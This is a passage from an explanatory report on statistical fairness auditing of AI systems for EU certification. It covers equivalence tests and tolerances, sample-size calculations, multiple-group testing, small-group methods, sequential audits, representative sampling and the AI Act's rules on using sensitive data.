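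There is a good case for presuming compliance when an authority wants to fine a provider or take a product off the market. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) designed a test for this purpose. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is within the tolerance, not that it is zero, and it establishes a violation only if the lower confidence limit for the gap is above the tolerance. With 1,000 people per group and a tolerance of 5 points, the measured gap would have to be at least about 8 points to establish a violation. For early warnings, where missing a problem is worse than a false alarm, they developed separate tests that catch more violations but raise more false alarms when the gap is near the tolerance.

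An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the provider, as does the draft European bias standard. This is reasonable because a certificate is permission to sell, and because the provider controls the system and usually holds the data. Refusing a certificate for lack of evidence is not a finding of discrimination, though providers may feel that the test treats them as guilty until proven innocent.

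A gap of 6 points in a sample of 1,000 per group would be too large to pass and too small to prove a violation. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts. A system passes if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to more data or to a follow-up procedure fixed in advance. The CV-screening tool gets this verdict with 1,000 people per group.

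### How confident should the assessor be?

In an equivalence test, the confidence level limits false certifications. At 95%, a tool whose true gap is exactly at the tolerance passes at most 5 times in 100, and a tool with a larger gap passes less often. The next table shows how a stricter level affects a tool that should pass, with true selection rates of 30% and 27%.

| Confidence level | Matching interval | Chance of passing with a true gap of 5 points | True gap of 3 points, 1,000 per group | True gap of 3 points, 10,000 per group |
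|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | At most 10% | 38% | 97% |
| 95% | 90% | At most 5% | 25% | 93% |
| 99% | 98% | At most 1% | 4% | 79% |

The share of certificates that are correct depends on how many of the submitted tools are within the limit, so a 95% confidence level does not mean that 95% of certificates are correct. Suppose providers submit 100 tools, each tested on 1,000 people per group. If 80 are within the limit, with a gap of 3 points, and 20 are just over it, about 20 of the tools within the limit and one of those over it will pass, so about one certificate in 21 is false. If 20 are within the limit and 80 are over it, with the same gaps as before, about five of the tools within the limit and four of those over it will pass, so nearly half of the certificates are false.

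Probability theory gives no reason to prefer a 5% significance level to any other. The statistician Ronald Fisher first stated the criterion formally in his 1925 textbook, but *On the origins of the .05 level of statistical significance* traces it to looser conventions already in use around 1900. *Justify Your Alpha* calls the 5% default suboptimal and recommends choosing a level that balances the false-positive and false-negative rates or minimises their total.

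A regulator could also weight the errors by the harm they do. *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* suggests choosing the significance level that minimizes the weighted average of the two error rates. Suppose an assessor has 10,000 people per group and needs to distinguish tools with a 3-point gap, which should pass, from tools with a 5-point gap, which should fail. If both errors are equally harmful, the best rate of false certification is about 6%. If a false certificate is ten times as harmful as a false refusal, the best rate is about 1%, and about 20% of the tools that should pass are refused.

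With this method, a provider could get a more lenient test by collecting less data, because the calculation relaxes the test when the sample is small. With only 1,000 people per group and both kinds of error weighted equally, the optimal rate of false certification would be about 31%. A regulator can remove this incentive by doing the calculation once, for the sample size it expects, and applying the resulting level to every provider.

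The calculation also depends on how many submitted tools are good. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* builds the expected cost from two parts. Applied to certification, it is

(1 − P) × α × C₀ + P × β × C₁,

where P is the share of tools that comply, α and β are the rates of false certification and false refusal, and C₀ and C₁ are their costs. Before the first round of certification, nobody knows P.

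P can also change with the rule, because providers decide what to submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) studied this for drug trials in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*. If a trial costs C and approval is worth R, a company with a useless drug gains αR − C on average by running the trial, so α has to be below C/R to deter it. Suppose a fairness test costs €20,000 and a certificate brings in €1 million. At the 5% level, a provider that knows its tool is over the limit can expect €50,000 from an attempt that costs €20,000. The level would have to be below 2% to deter that provider.

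Bates and colleagues also proved that, as long as applicants do not lose money overall, at most αR/C of the approvals are false. Setting α to C/(4R), or 0.5% in this example, limits that share to a quarter. Assuming that drug trials cost $50 million, they concluded that American approval rules were stricter than necessary for drugs that would earn $1 billion to $10 billion, and possibly too lax for those earning $100 billion. Their model leaves out lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, which also discourage bad applications. In Europe, fines under the AI Act would be a further deterrent.

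A strict level can deter good applicants too. A small vendor with a fair tool for a niche market might not be able to afford a test at the 99% confidence level. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) extended the model to companies that choose the size of their trials, and counted a good product that nobody submits as an error. Using data on three categories of drugs, they found that the usual 5% significance level was about right for a product with median revenue.

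A provider wrongly refused a fairness certificate can often come back with more data, whereas a wrongly granted certificate stays in force until somebody notices. That favours a confidence level of at least 95%, and 99% where a wrong decision by the tool is hard to undo, such as stopping someone's benefits. The regulator should publish its chosen level together with the tolerance, because each is hard to interpret without the other.

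### Why the tolerance has to come first

An equivalence test protects applicants only if the provider cannot choose the tolerance to suit the result. Campbell and Gustafson describe the extreme case, in which someone calculates the confidence interval first and then sets the tolerance just beyond the end farther from zero, so that every tool passes, however unfair it is. For the sample of 1,000 people per group, whose interval ends at 6.3 points, that tolerance would be 6.4 points.

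The provider could also make the tool pass by keeping the 5-point tolerance and declaring afterwards that 83% confidence is enough. The confidence level therefore needs to be set in advance, as do the measure, the groups and the method of calculation.

Drug makers conventionally have to show that a new formulation's uptake is between 80% and 125% of the old one's. Advisers to European drug regulators said that a company whose confidence interval turns out to be 90% to 115% may claim that narrower range, but a company whose interval is 75% to 120% may not widen the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson note that this rule encourages companies to declare the largest limits they can and tighten them later. A provider allowed to set its own fairness tolerance has the same incentive.

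A tolerance declared early can still be unreasonable. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran allowed its rate of strokes and similar events to exceed the standard drug's by up to 2 percentage points, and both met that margin. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the margin too generous. The agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

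A tolerance chosen late can still be valid if it comes from a source other than the data. The maker of an inhaled insulin set no margin for one of its trials. The FDA's statistician applied the standard margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 points on a measure of blood sugar, and accepted the result because the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that what matters is the margin's independence from the data, and they recommend leaving the choice to a party with no stake in the outcome.

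A rule that only requires providers to set the tolerance before testing, as the draft bias standard does, lets them choose one they already expect to meet. By the time of the formal test, a provider has usually run its tool many times during development and has a good idea of the gap. It can set a tolerance comfortably above that gap, date the document correctly and pass. A limit set by a public authority would not depend on the provider's earlier results.

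### Testing an algorithm that always gives the same answer

The comparisons so far have been between two raw selection rates, but auditors often need to allow for legitimate differences between groups. They usually do this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor contributes to an outcome. Huang and Hooker argue that the usual error calculation for such audits is wrong.

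The ordinary formula assumes that the outcome contains random noise. If two people with identical records earn different salaries, the model treats the difference as chance. But most pricing algorithms are deterministic, so the same customer details always produce the same price. The model's predictions still differ from the actual prices because the model is simpler than the algorithm, but these errors are not random. For instance, an insurer may add surcharges for particular districts. If minority neighbourhoods are concentrated there, the errors will tend to be larger in those neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

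The ordinary formula for the uncertainty of the estimates is

σ̂²(XᵀX)⁻¹,

where X is the table of customer details and σ̂² is the average squared miss. It applies this one average to every case. The corrected formula uses each case's own miss, rᵢ:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹,

where xᵢ contains the details of case i. Statisticians call this a "sandwich" estimator and have long used it for noise of uneven size. Huang and Hooker use a version called HC3, which enlarges the misses of unusual cases because the model bends towards them. The remaining uncertainty comes from which cases happened to be in the sample.

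A CV-screening tool is usually deterministic too, but this does not undermine the equivalence test above, because its standard error already treats the applicants as the source of randomness and calculates the variation separately for each group. The correction is needed when an assessor uses a regression to adjust for experience, occupation or other factors.

Huang and Hooker tested their method on car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data cover 34 insurers and 923 zip codes in Illinois, including 104 where at least half the population is non-white. They compared prices in these 104 areas with prices in mostly white ones, adjusting for the average cost of claims in each area and for whether it was in Chicago. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. Because the ordinary formula gives standard errors that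 are too small for some insurers and too large for others, an auditor cannot correct it simply by adding a safety margin.

Huang and Hooker set two tolerances. The estimated price difference alone, not its whole interval, had to be under 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year, while the whole 90% interval for the ratio of prices had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. Drivers in minority areas paid an estimated $34 to $158 (9% to 43%) more a year than drivers in white areas with comparable risk.

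The choice of tolerance mattered more here than the choice of test. All 34 insurers failed because of the 5% limit on the price difference. On the ratio alone, 17 would have passed, eight would have received "insufficient information" and nine would have failed, according to the full results. These counts conflict with a remark in the text that no interval came near the ratio's limit. The price differences were so large that an ordinary significance test would also have flagged all 34 insurers, with or without the corrected errors.

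The correction made a much larger difference to a second test, for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted factor stands in for a protected characteristic. As in Colorado's draft rule for life insurers, the auditor checks how far the weight of the suspect factor shifts when the model also includes the protected characteristic. If φ and φ′ are the weights in the two models, the variance of the shift is

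Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′).

Standard practice leaves out the last term, as if the two models came from separate data. But both models describe the same prices, so their errors largely cancel out. Including the term reduced the standard error by 92% on average and raised the number of insurers with a significant shift in the weight of claims costs from none to all 34. Metropolitan Property & Casualty's shift of 12.5%, for example, was 1.3 standard errors without the term and 15.7 with it.

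To avoid flagging trivial shifts, Huang and Hooker also required a shift of more than 10%. Sixteen insurers had shifts that large. This is an improvement on Colorado's draft, which had no minimum. But the 10% is their own judgement, and most of the 16 would have fallen below a cut-off of 12%.

They present the results as an illustration rather than a verdict on any insurer, for good reasons. Every quote was for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The data describe neighbourhoods, so they cannot show whether an insurer charges two neighbours differently. The claims cost figures pool different insurers' claims in each area from 2012 to 2014, and the insurance industry disputes that they reflect each company's own risks. The intervals also treat the zip codes as a random sample from a larger set, an assumption that suits job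 applicants better than a list of places in one state.

### A company applies a tolerance to its own system

Anterior, an American company, sells software for "prior authorization", in which a health insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. The software either recommends approval or passes the case to a human. Three of the company's staff tested it for fairness in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026).

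The evaluation compared error rates rather than approval rates, because medical guidelines can legitimately lead to different approval rates for men and women or for young and old. An error was any case in which the software disagreed with a nurse who had reviewed it. A z-test served only as a first screen. The main rule was that the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates had to lie entirely between −5 and +5 percentage points. This is stricter than using the usual 90% interval and limits false passes to 2.5% instead of 5%. The evaluation also aimed for a power of at least 80%, where power is the chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

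The evaluation covered 7,166 cases. The software's error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 0.7 percentage points. Results were similar for age and a rough indicator of income, and the company concluded there was no meaningful disparity on any of the three.

Race was harder to judge because it was recorded in only 920 cases. The error rates were 6.7% for non-white patients and 7.3% for white patients, and the interval for the difference, from −4.8 to 3.7 points, was just within the tolerance. But the power was only 51%, and when the analysis adjusted for the medical guideline and one other characteristic at a time, all three intervals extended beyond 5 points. Selvaraj and colleagues called the result inconclusive. A company that wanted a favourable result could have reported the unadjusted interval as a pass, or the z-test's p-value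 of 0.80 as proof of no bias.

The 5-point tolerance is much less convincing. With error rates of around 6%, it would allow one group an error rate of 11%, almost twice the other's. The company says that 5 points is the smallest difference that matters in its workflow, but it chose the figure itself and gives no further justification. A 2-point limit would have left the results for income inconclusive as well, since that interval ran from −2.6 to 2.8 points.

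The measure also combines two errors with different effects. A false approval gives a patient a treatment that the guideline does not support, while an unnecessary escalation makes a patient wait. If the software made only the first error for white patients and only the second for non-white patients, at 6% each, the difference in error rates would be zero. An outside assessor could ask for separate intervals for the two errors, which Anterior could calculate from its existing records.

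## How much data does a verdict need?

Anterior could not determine whether its software was fair across racial groups, because too few of its cases included the patient's race. An assessor can estimate how many cases are needed before collecting any data. The number depends on the tolerance, the confidence level and the selection rates, but above all on how far the tool's true gap is from the tolerance.

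### Calculating the sample size

Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the equivalence test allows at most 5% false certifications, and the CV-screening tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 27% for women. The provider wants 80% power, which here means an 80% chance that the tool passes.

The tool passes if the measured gap is at least 1.645 standard errors below the tolerance. The measured gap varies around the true gap of 3 points, and in 80% of samples it is no more than 0.842 standard errors above it. The 2 points between the true gap and the tolerance therefore have to equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. Writing out the standard error for n people per group and solving for n gives

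n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (ε − Δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, ε is the tolerance and Δ the true gap. The result is 6.18 × 0.407 / 0.0004, or about 6,300 people per group.

If the tool treats men and women alike, the measured gap has 5 points of room instead of 2. But the tool can now fail by appearing to favour either men or women, so only 10% of samples may fall outside the limit on each side. That replaces 0.842 with 1.282, and the test needs about 1,440 people per group. Some published formulas are stricter. For equivalence trials, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* uses 1.96 where this calculation uses 1.645, which would raise 1,440 to about 1,770.

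| True gap (men's selection rate 30%) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 1,440 |
| 1 point | 1,680 |
| 2 points | 2,830 |
| 3 points | 6,300 |
| 4 points | 24,900 |

The required sample quadruples when the distance between the tool's gap and the tolerance falls from 2 points to 1. A provider whose tool has a 4-point gap may find it cheaper to improve the tool than to collect the evidence, since reducing the gap to 2 points cuts the sample by almost 90%. The sample also depends on the tolerance and confidence level the regulator chooses. For the tool with a 3-point gap, a tolerance of 10 points would lower the number from 6,300 to about 510 per group, while a confidence level of 99% would raise it to about 10,200.

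The provider does not know the true rates when it plans the test. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) suggests estimating them from the training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. Its formula is for an outside auditor who presumes that the system complies and wants to prove a violation. With a tolerance of 5 points and a true gap of 8 points (30% against 22%), proving a violation with 80% power takes about 3,300 people per group. A few hundred applications will rarely be enough to prove either compliance or a violation.

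An audit result close to the tolerance can pass or fail depending on the computer's arithmetic. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compared audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as less precise arithmetic. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the 5-point limit changed with the settings, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded the limit did.

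### Some measures need more people than others

An equivalence test for equal opportunity with a 5-point tolerance needs about 1,100 qualified people per group if the tool invites 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups. If half of the men and a fifth of the women are qualified, the test needs data on about 2,200 men and 5,500 women.

The required sample sizes can differ far more when the tolerance is a ratio. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calculates sample sizes for medical models with a permitted ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 between groups. In its standard case, a quarter of the patients have the disease, a quarter belong to the disadvantaged group, and the model finds 75% of the cases in each group. Showing that the ratio of the groups' detection rates is within the permitted range takes about 1,200 patients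 in total, compared with about 11,100 for the ratio of their miss rates.

The same permitted ratio can be much stricter for the cases a model misses than for the cases it finds, even though both rates describe the same patients and errors. If the model finds 75% of cases in one group, the ratio allows it to find anything from 60% to 94% in the other. Applied to the 25% it misses, the ratio allows only 20% to 31%. Watson and colleagues applied the calculation to a published model for predicting the return of bowel cancer, tested on 4,230 patients. The data gave a high chance of establishing equivalence for the cases found and practically none for the cases missed. A regulator who prefers ratios should therefore specify which rate to compare, or a provider will naturally pick the one that is easier to pass.

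Rare outcomes also require larger samples. If only 1% of patients have the disease, the required sample grows from 1,200 to about 30,700, because nearly everyone in it is healthy and contributes nothing to the comparison.

### A group that makes up 2% of applicants

Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 2% of applicants, and the assessor compares it with everyone else using applications drawn at random from the whole pool. If both groups have a selection rate of 30%, the test needs about 36,700 applications, about 730 of them from the minority. If the minority's rate is 27% and everyone else's is still 30%, the test needs about 156,000 applications, about 3,100 of them from the minority.

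The minority count is lower than the 1,440 and 6,300 above because the majority group is so large that its selection rate is known almost exactly. Adding more majority applications would barely lower the count further, because the test would still need at least 720 people from the minority in the first case and about 3,050 in the second.

An employer that receives 10,000 applications a year gets 200 from this group. With one year of data and selection rates near 30%, the 90% confidence interval extends more than 5 points to either side of the measured gap, so it cannot fit within the tolerance even if the measured gap is zero. The employer would need nearly four years of applications to have an 80% chance of passing if the true gap were zero, and more than 15 years if it were 3 points.

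Singh and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the assessor draws from each group separately. The most efficient split is proportional to how much the outcome varies within each group (its standard deviation), which for selection rates of 30% and 27% is almost half and half. This cuts the total sample from 156,000 to about 12,600, which saves a great deal of money when an expert must judge each case, for example to decide who was qualified. But the minority group must still have enough applicants to sample. If it makes up 2% of the pool, finding 6,300 members means looking through the records of 315,000 people.

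A vendor that sells to many employers can pool their applications. The verdict then describes the average across those employers, which can hide a gap at one of them.

Medical audits also have too little data. *KAISEN* (2026), on auditing clinical risk models, simulated how often a test would detect a 5-point gap. The test detected the gap 15% of the time with 1,000 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. None of the 78 patient subgroups in the actual audit had 8,000 members. The median subgroup had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

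### Testing many groups at once

A certificate that covers several groups requires several tests. Whether the assessor must correct for the number of tests depends on what the tests assume.

If the system must pass an equivalence test for every group, the significance level of each test needs no correction for the number of tests. Suppose each test uses a 5% level and the tool exceeds the tolerance for older women. It would be falsely certified only if it passed the test for older women, which happens at most 5% of the time, and passed all the other tests too, so extra tests can only lower the chance of a false certificate. Drug researchers use the same rule when a treatment must succeed on all of several outcomes, and *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* confirms that the significance level can stay unchanged.

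A fair tool becomes more likely to fail certification as the number of tests it must pass grows. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* points out that in drug trials, two independent tests with 80% power each will both succeed only 64% of the time. If a certificate required ten such tests, a perfectly fair tool would pass them all only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

For the tool to have an 80% chance of passing all ten comparisons, each comparison needs a power of about 98%. If the true gaps are zero, that takes about 2,600 people per group instead of 1,440. If they are 3 points, it takes about 13,600 instead of 6,300. The required numbers would be a little lower when all the comparisons share a reference group, such as white men, because their results then tend to be correlated.

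An audit that aims to find violations has the opposite problem, because each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. If there are no gaps, two independent significance tests at the 5% level have a 9.8% chance of producing at least one false alarm, as *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons* notes. The chance rises to 40% with ten tests and to 96% with 64, one for each combination of six protected characteristics.

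The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten groups and a 5% significance level, the auditor reports a violation only if a group's p-value is below 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% but misses many real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of reported violations that are false. The auditor ranks the m groups by p-value from smallest to largest, finds the last group whose p-value is no greater than its rank times 5%/m, and reports that group and every group before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values among ten groups are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.8% and 3%, and the rest are above 10%. The limits for those five are 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, so the auditor reports the first four groups. The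 auditor would report two groups with the Bonferroni correction and five with no correction.

Overlapping groups complicate the testing, because an older woman's application counts towards the results for women, for older people and for older women. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) avoids this by treating everyone as a member of exactly one group. Tang and colleagues combined Benjamini–Hochberg with their test for exceeding a tolerance, but their proof also covers only groups that do not overlap. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), Cherian and Candès proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still works in large samples with any pattern of overlap, as long as the outcome has two values, such as "invite" and "reject".

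These corrections suit an investigator deciding which groups to examine more closely. In a certification scheme that presumes compliance, they would help the provider. Testing 64 groups with a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold for a violation from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.4, so a provider could add dozens of irrelevant groups to the audit to make a tool that treats older women badly more likely to pass.

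### Groups too small to judge

The usual formulas fail for very small groups. If a tool rejects both members of a group of two, the measured selection rate is 0% and the estimated variation, p(1 − p), is also zero, which implies that the rate is certain even though there is hardly any evidence for it.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that changes with group size. The method compares each group with everyone else. It first counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions for both. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the measured gap by its standard error, much like the z-test.

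If any count is below 30, the method switches to Bayesian statistics, which use the data to update a starting assumption (the "prior"). The prior adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts. A computer then draws thousands of sets of selection rates that are plausible given these counts, and calculates the gap for each set. The middle 95% of these gaps form a "credible interval", and the method reports a violation if that interval excludes zero.

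Ferrara and colleagues tried this on US census records, using a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the 95% intervals, in percentage points, for the gap between each of four groups and everyone else.

| Group | Size | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
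| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the group of two, the Wald interval is far too narrow and would count as proof of a violation, while the Bayesian interval is almost 70 points wide. For the larger groups the methods nearly agree, and the exact switching point, set at 30, made little difference. Over 20 random splits of the data into training and test records, the method found 1,097 violations with the switch at 20, 30 or 40, but 1,159 with the switch at 1.

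They also compared the method with a 10-point limit used alone, on the census data and on the COMPAS data about reoffending. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the limit alone indicated a violation in about half of the 20 divisions of the data, depending on which people happened to be in the test records. The new method gave the same result every time.

The choice of prior matters when a group is very small. Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data, and one of these narrowed the interval for the group of two people from (−19.0, 48.8) to (−24.0, 1.4), although the data for those two people had not changed. An assessor who uses the method should fix the prior in advance rather than leave the choice to the provider.

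Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, the method can't report a violation for a group of fewer than 35 people, even if all of them are rejected. A group of 35 is just large enough, because all 35 would be rejected by chance only about 2.5% of the time. Ferrara and colleagues call the range below this minimum the "no-power" zone. For a tool that rejects 70% of applicants, the zone ends at about ten people.

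Like other significance tests, the method is a weak basis for a certificate because it presumes that the gap is zero, so a group of 12 will nearly always come out as "no violation". The Bayesian interval would still be useful in an equivalence test, which would pass the tool only if a 90% credible interval fell within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the tool could never pass on a group of 12, which is the right result for so little data.

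A scheme that required a pass for every small group would certify no system. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated data with a 15-point gap and detected it in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. It recommends treating groups without a clear result as unresolved, then collecting more data or combining related groups. If there is reason to suspect harm, the auditor should look for other kinds of evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which features of an application it uses.

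A certificate could likewise name the groups for which the provider has shown compliance and list the others as unresolved, with the number of people tested and the confidence interval. The regulator should decide which groups must pass, because a provider that could choose would have a reason to split a badly treated group into parts too small to judge.

### Stopping early when the answer is clear

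A fixed sample size wastes effort on tools that are obviously fair or unfair. If a tool invites 50% of men and 10% of women, the assessor does not need 6,300 of each to detect the difference. A sequential audit examines applications one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, designed such an audit around a likelihood ratio. The likelihood is the probability of the observed decisions under a given pair of selection rates. If the tool has invited s₁ of n₁ men and s₂ of n₂ women, it is

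L(p₁, p₂) = p₁^s₁ × (1 − p₁)^(n₁ − s₁) × p₂^s₂ × (1 − p₂)^(n₂ − s₂).

After each application, the auditor finds the pair of rates that fits the data best among all pairs whose gap exceeds the tolerance, and the pair that fits best among those within it. The test statistic is

Λ = log(highest L with a gap above the tolerance / highest L with a gap within it).

A positive Λ favours a violation and a negative one favours compliance. The stopping bounds come from the auditor's target error rates, α = 5% for wrongly reporting a violation and β = 20% for wrongly accepting a system. The audit reports a violation when Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α) = 2.77, and accepts the system when Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)) = −1.56. If Λ reaches neither bound within 4,000 applications, or the records run out first, the verdict is inconclusive.

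In large samples, the magnitude of Λ is roughly half the square of the number of standard errors between the measured gap and the tolerance. The audit therefore reports a violation once the measured gap is about 2.35 standard errors above the tolerance, but accepts the system once the gap is only about 1.77 standard errors below it. For the CV-screening tool with rates of 30% and 27%, Λ would be about −0.5 after 1,000 people per group, so the audit would continue. If the measured gap stayed at 3 points, the audit would need about 3,200 people per group to accept the tool, which is beyond the budget.

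Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested models that predict income from two sets of US census data, with sex as the protected characteristic and a tolerance of 5 points. They ran each audit 20 times, with the records in a different random order each time. The table covers five of the eight combinations of model and measure.

| Measure | True gap | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive | Average number of records |
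|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| Selection rates | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| Equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| Equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 70% | 0% | 30% | 2,711 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.9 points | 90% | 10% | 0% | 1,257 |

When the gap was more than three times the tolerance, the audit needed about 5% of the budget and was always right. When the gap was 7.5 points, it usually reached no verdict. Simply comparing the measured gap with the tolerance after using the full budget gave the right answer in 95% to 100% of runs. But this result makes the simple comparison look more reliable than it is, at least for the 7.5-point gap. The comparison could not have been wrong in that case, because the budget covered all 3,362 available records and those same records defined the correct answer.

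Access to the model's internal scores (its "logits"), instead of just its decisions, reduced the average number of records needed for the 9.2-point gap from 2,349 to 708. It did not help with equal opportunity, and a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in decisions.

This audit would need some changes before it could be used for certification. Its null hypothesis is compliance, so the 5% error rate applies to false accusations against the provider, while the nominal rate of false certification is 20%. A certifier could swap the two rates, which would move the bounds to about 1.56 for a violation and −2.77 for acceptance, but fair tools would then need more data to pass.

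The error rates are also only targets. The formulas for the bounds come from an older test that compares two fixed hypotheses, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that they hold exactly when the auditor picks the best-fitting rates after every record. None of the 120 runs on models that exceeded the tolerance ended in acceptance, but the smallest gap among those models was 7.5 points, and false certificates are most likely for models just over the tolerance. Other sequential methods guarantee the error rate however long the test runs, which matters most for monitoring a system already in use.

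### Whom the sample must represent

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the assessor has drawn people at random from the population the certificate covers, such as applicants for engineering posts.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) propose three requirements for certifying AI: a precise definition of where the system will be used, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a test on independent random samples. Nessler and Hochreiter work at research institutions in Upper Austria, including the Johannes Kepler University Linz, and Doms works at the certification company TÜV Austria. They criticised the draft AI Act for requiring "sufficiently representative" data without saying what the data should represent or that the test sample should be random. The phrase remains in the final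 law.

Nobody can write down the probability of every possible job application, so Nessler and colleagues define the population by describing in words a procedure for drawing one random case at a time. The description should be clear enough that people who know the field but did not develop the system would understand it in the same way. For the CV-screening tool, it might read: "List all engineering vacancies that Danish employers with more than 250 staff advertised in the past 12 months. Pick a vacancy at random, with a chance proportional to its number of applications, then pick one of those applications at random." This sets the country, trade, employer size and period, and the certificate would apply only within those limits.

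The procedure also shows when a sample is less varied than it looks. If the tool's gap differs between employers, data on 6,300 women from three companies is weak evidence about the gap at a fourth, even though the formula would treat the women as 6,300 independent cases.

Nessler and colleagues insist that no information about the test cases may reach the people or programs that develop the system. They reject even carefully assembled fixed test sets. If a commercially valuable certificate depended on a known collection of CVs, developers would eventually adjust their tools to it, deliberately or not. A tool could then show a gap of 1 point on the official collection and 12 points on real applicants. Drawing a fresh sample after training prevents this.

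They apply the same reasoning to training data. A balanced training set does not guarantee a fair system, because the learning process does not give every example equal influence. They conclude that only a test of the finished system can show whether it discriminates, and that rules on how developers compose their training data are "at best futile and at worst counterproductive". The argument for testing is convincing, but the conclusion about rules goes too far for fairness, because examining the training data can reveal why a tool rejects women and catch problems before the product is finished. TÜV Austria sells certificates based on this kind of testing, so it would gain if the law required them.

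Fresh random samples are expensive, but Nessler and colleagues accept that collecting them is often unavoidable. They allow an assessor to sample some kinds of cases more often than others if the calculation corrects for it, so the assessor could oversample a small minority. But employers may refuse to share applications, and applicants may decline to state their ethnic origin. When the sample does not match the intended population, Singh and colleagues advise that the conclusion should refer to the population actually sampled. An assessor who relied on five employers that volunteered would have to state that on the certificate.

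Independence also depends on who draws the sample. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider of a recruitment tool tests its own product, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it discarded an unfavourable sample and drew another. A tool whose true gap is exactly at the tolerance has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so testing it on ten fresh samples gives it up to a 40% chance of passing at least once. The provider should register each test before drawing the sample and report every result.

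## How can an assessor check the result when data and access are limited?

An assessor who compares groups has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Sex and age are usually easy to infer because most CVs contain enough clues. Ethnic origin, disability and religion are harder because employers often do not ask about them and providers often have no record of them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that indirect discrimination is difficult to detect without such data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts the use of these data and has no specific exemption for detecting bias, but the AI Act provides one.

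### When may a provider use sensitive data?

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The provider of the CV-screening tool can therefore compare women with men under the ordinary rules. To compare ethnic groups, it needs the exemption in Article 4a, which the amending regulation added in July 2026.

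Article 4a lets the provider of a high-risk system process special categories of personal data "exceptionally", only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must limit re-use, pseudonymise the data, control and document who sees them, and keep them from other parties. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for developers, with questions about access logs, retention and deletion.

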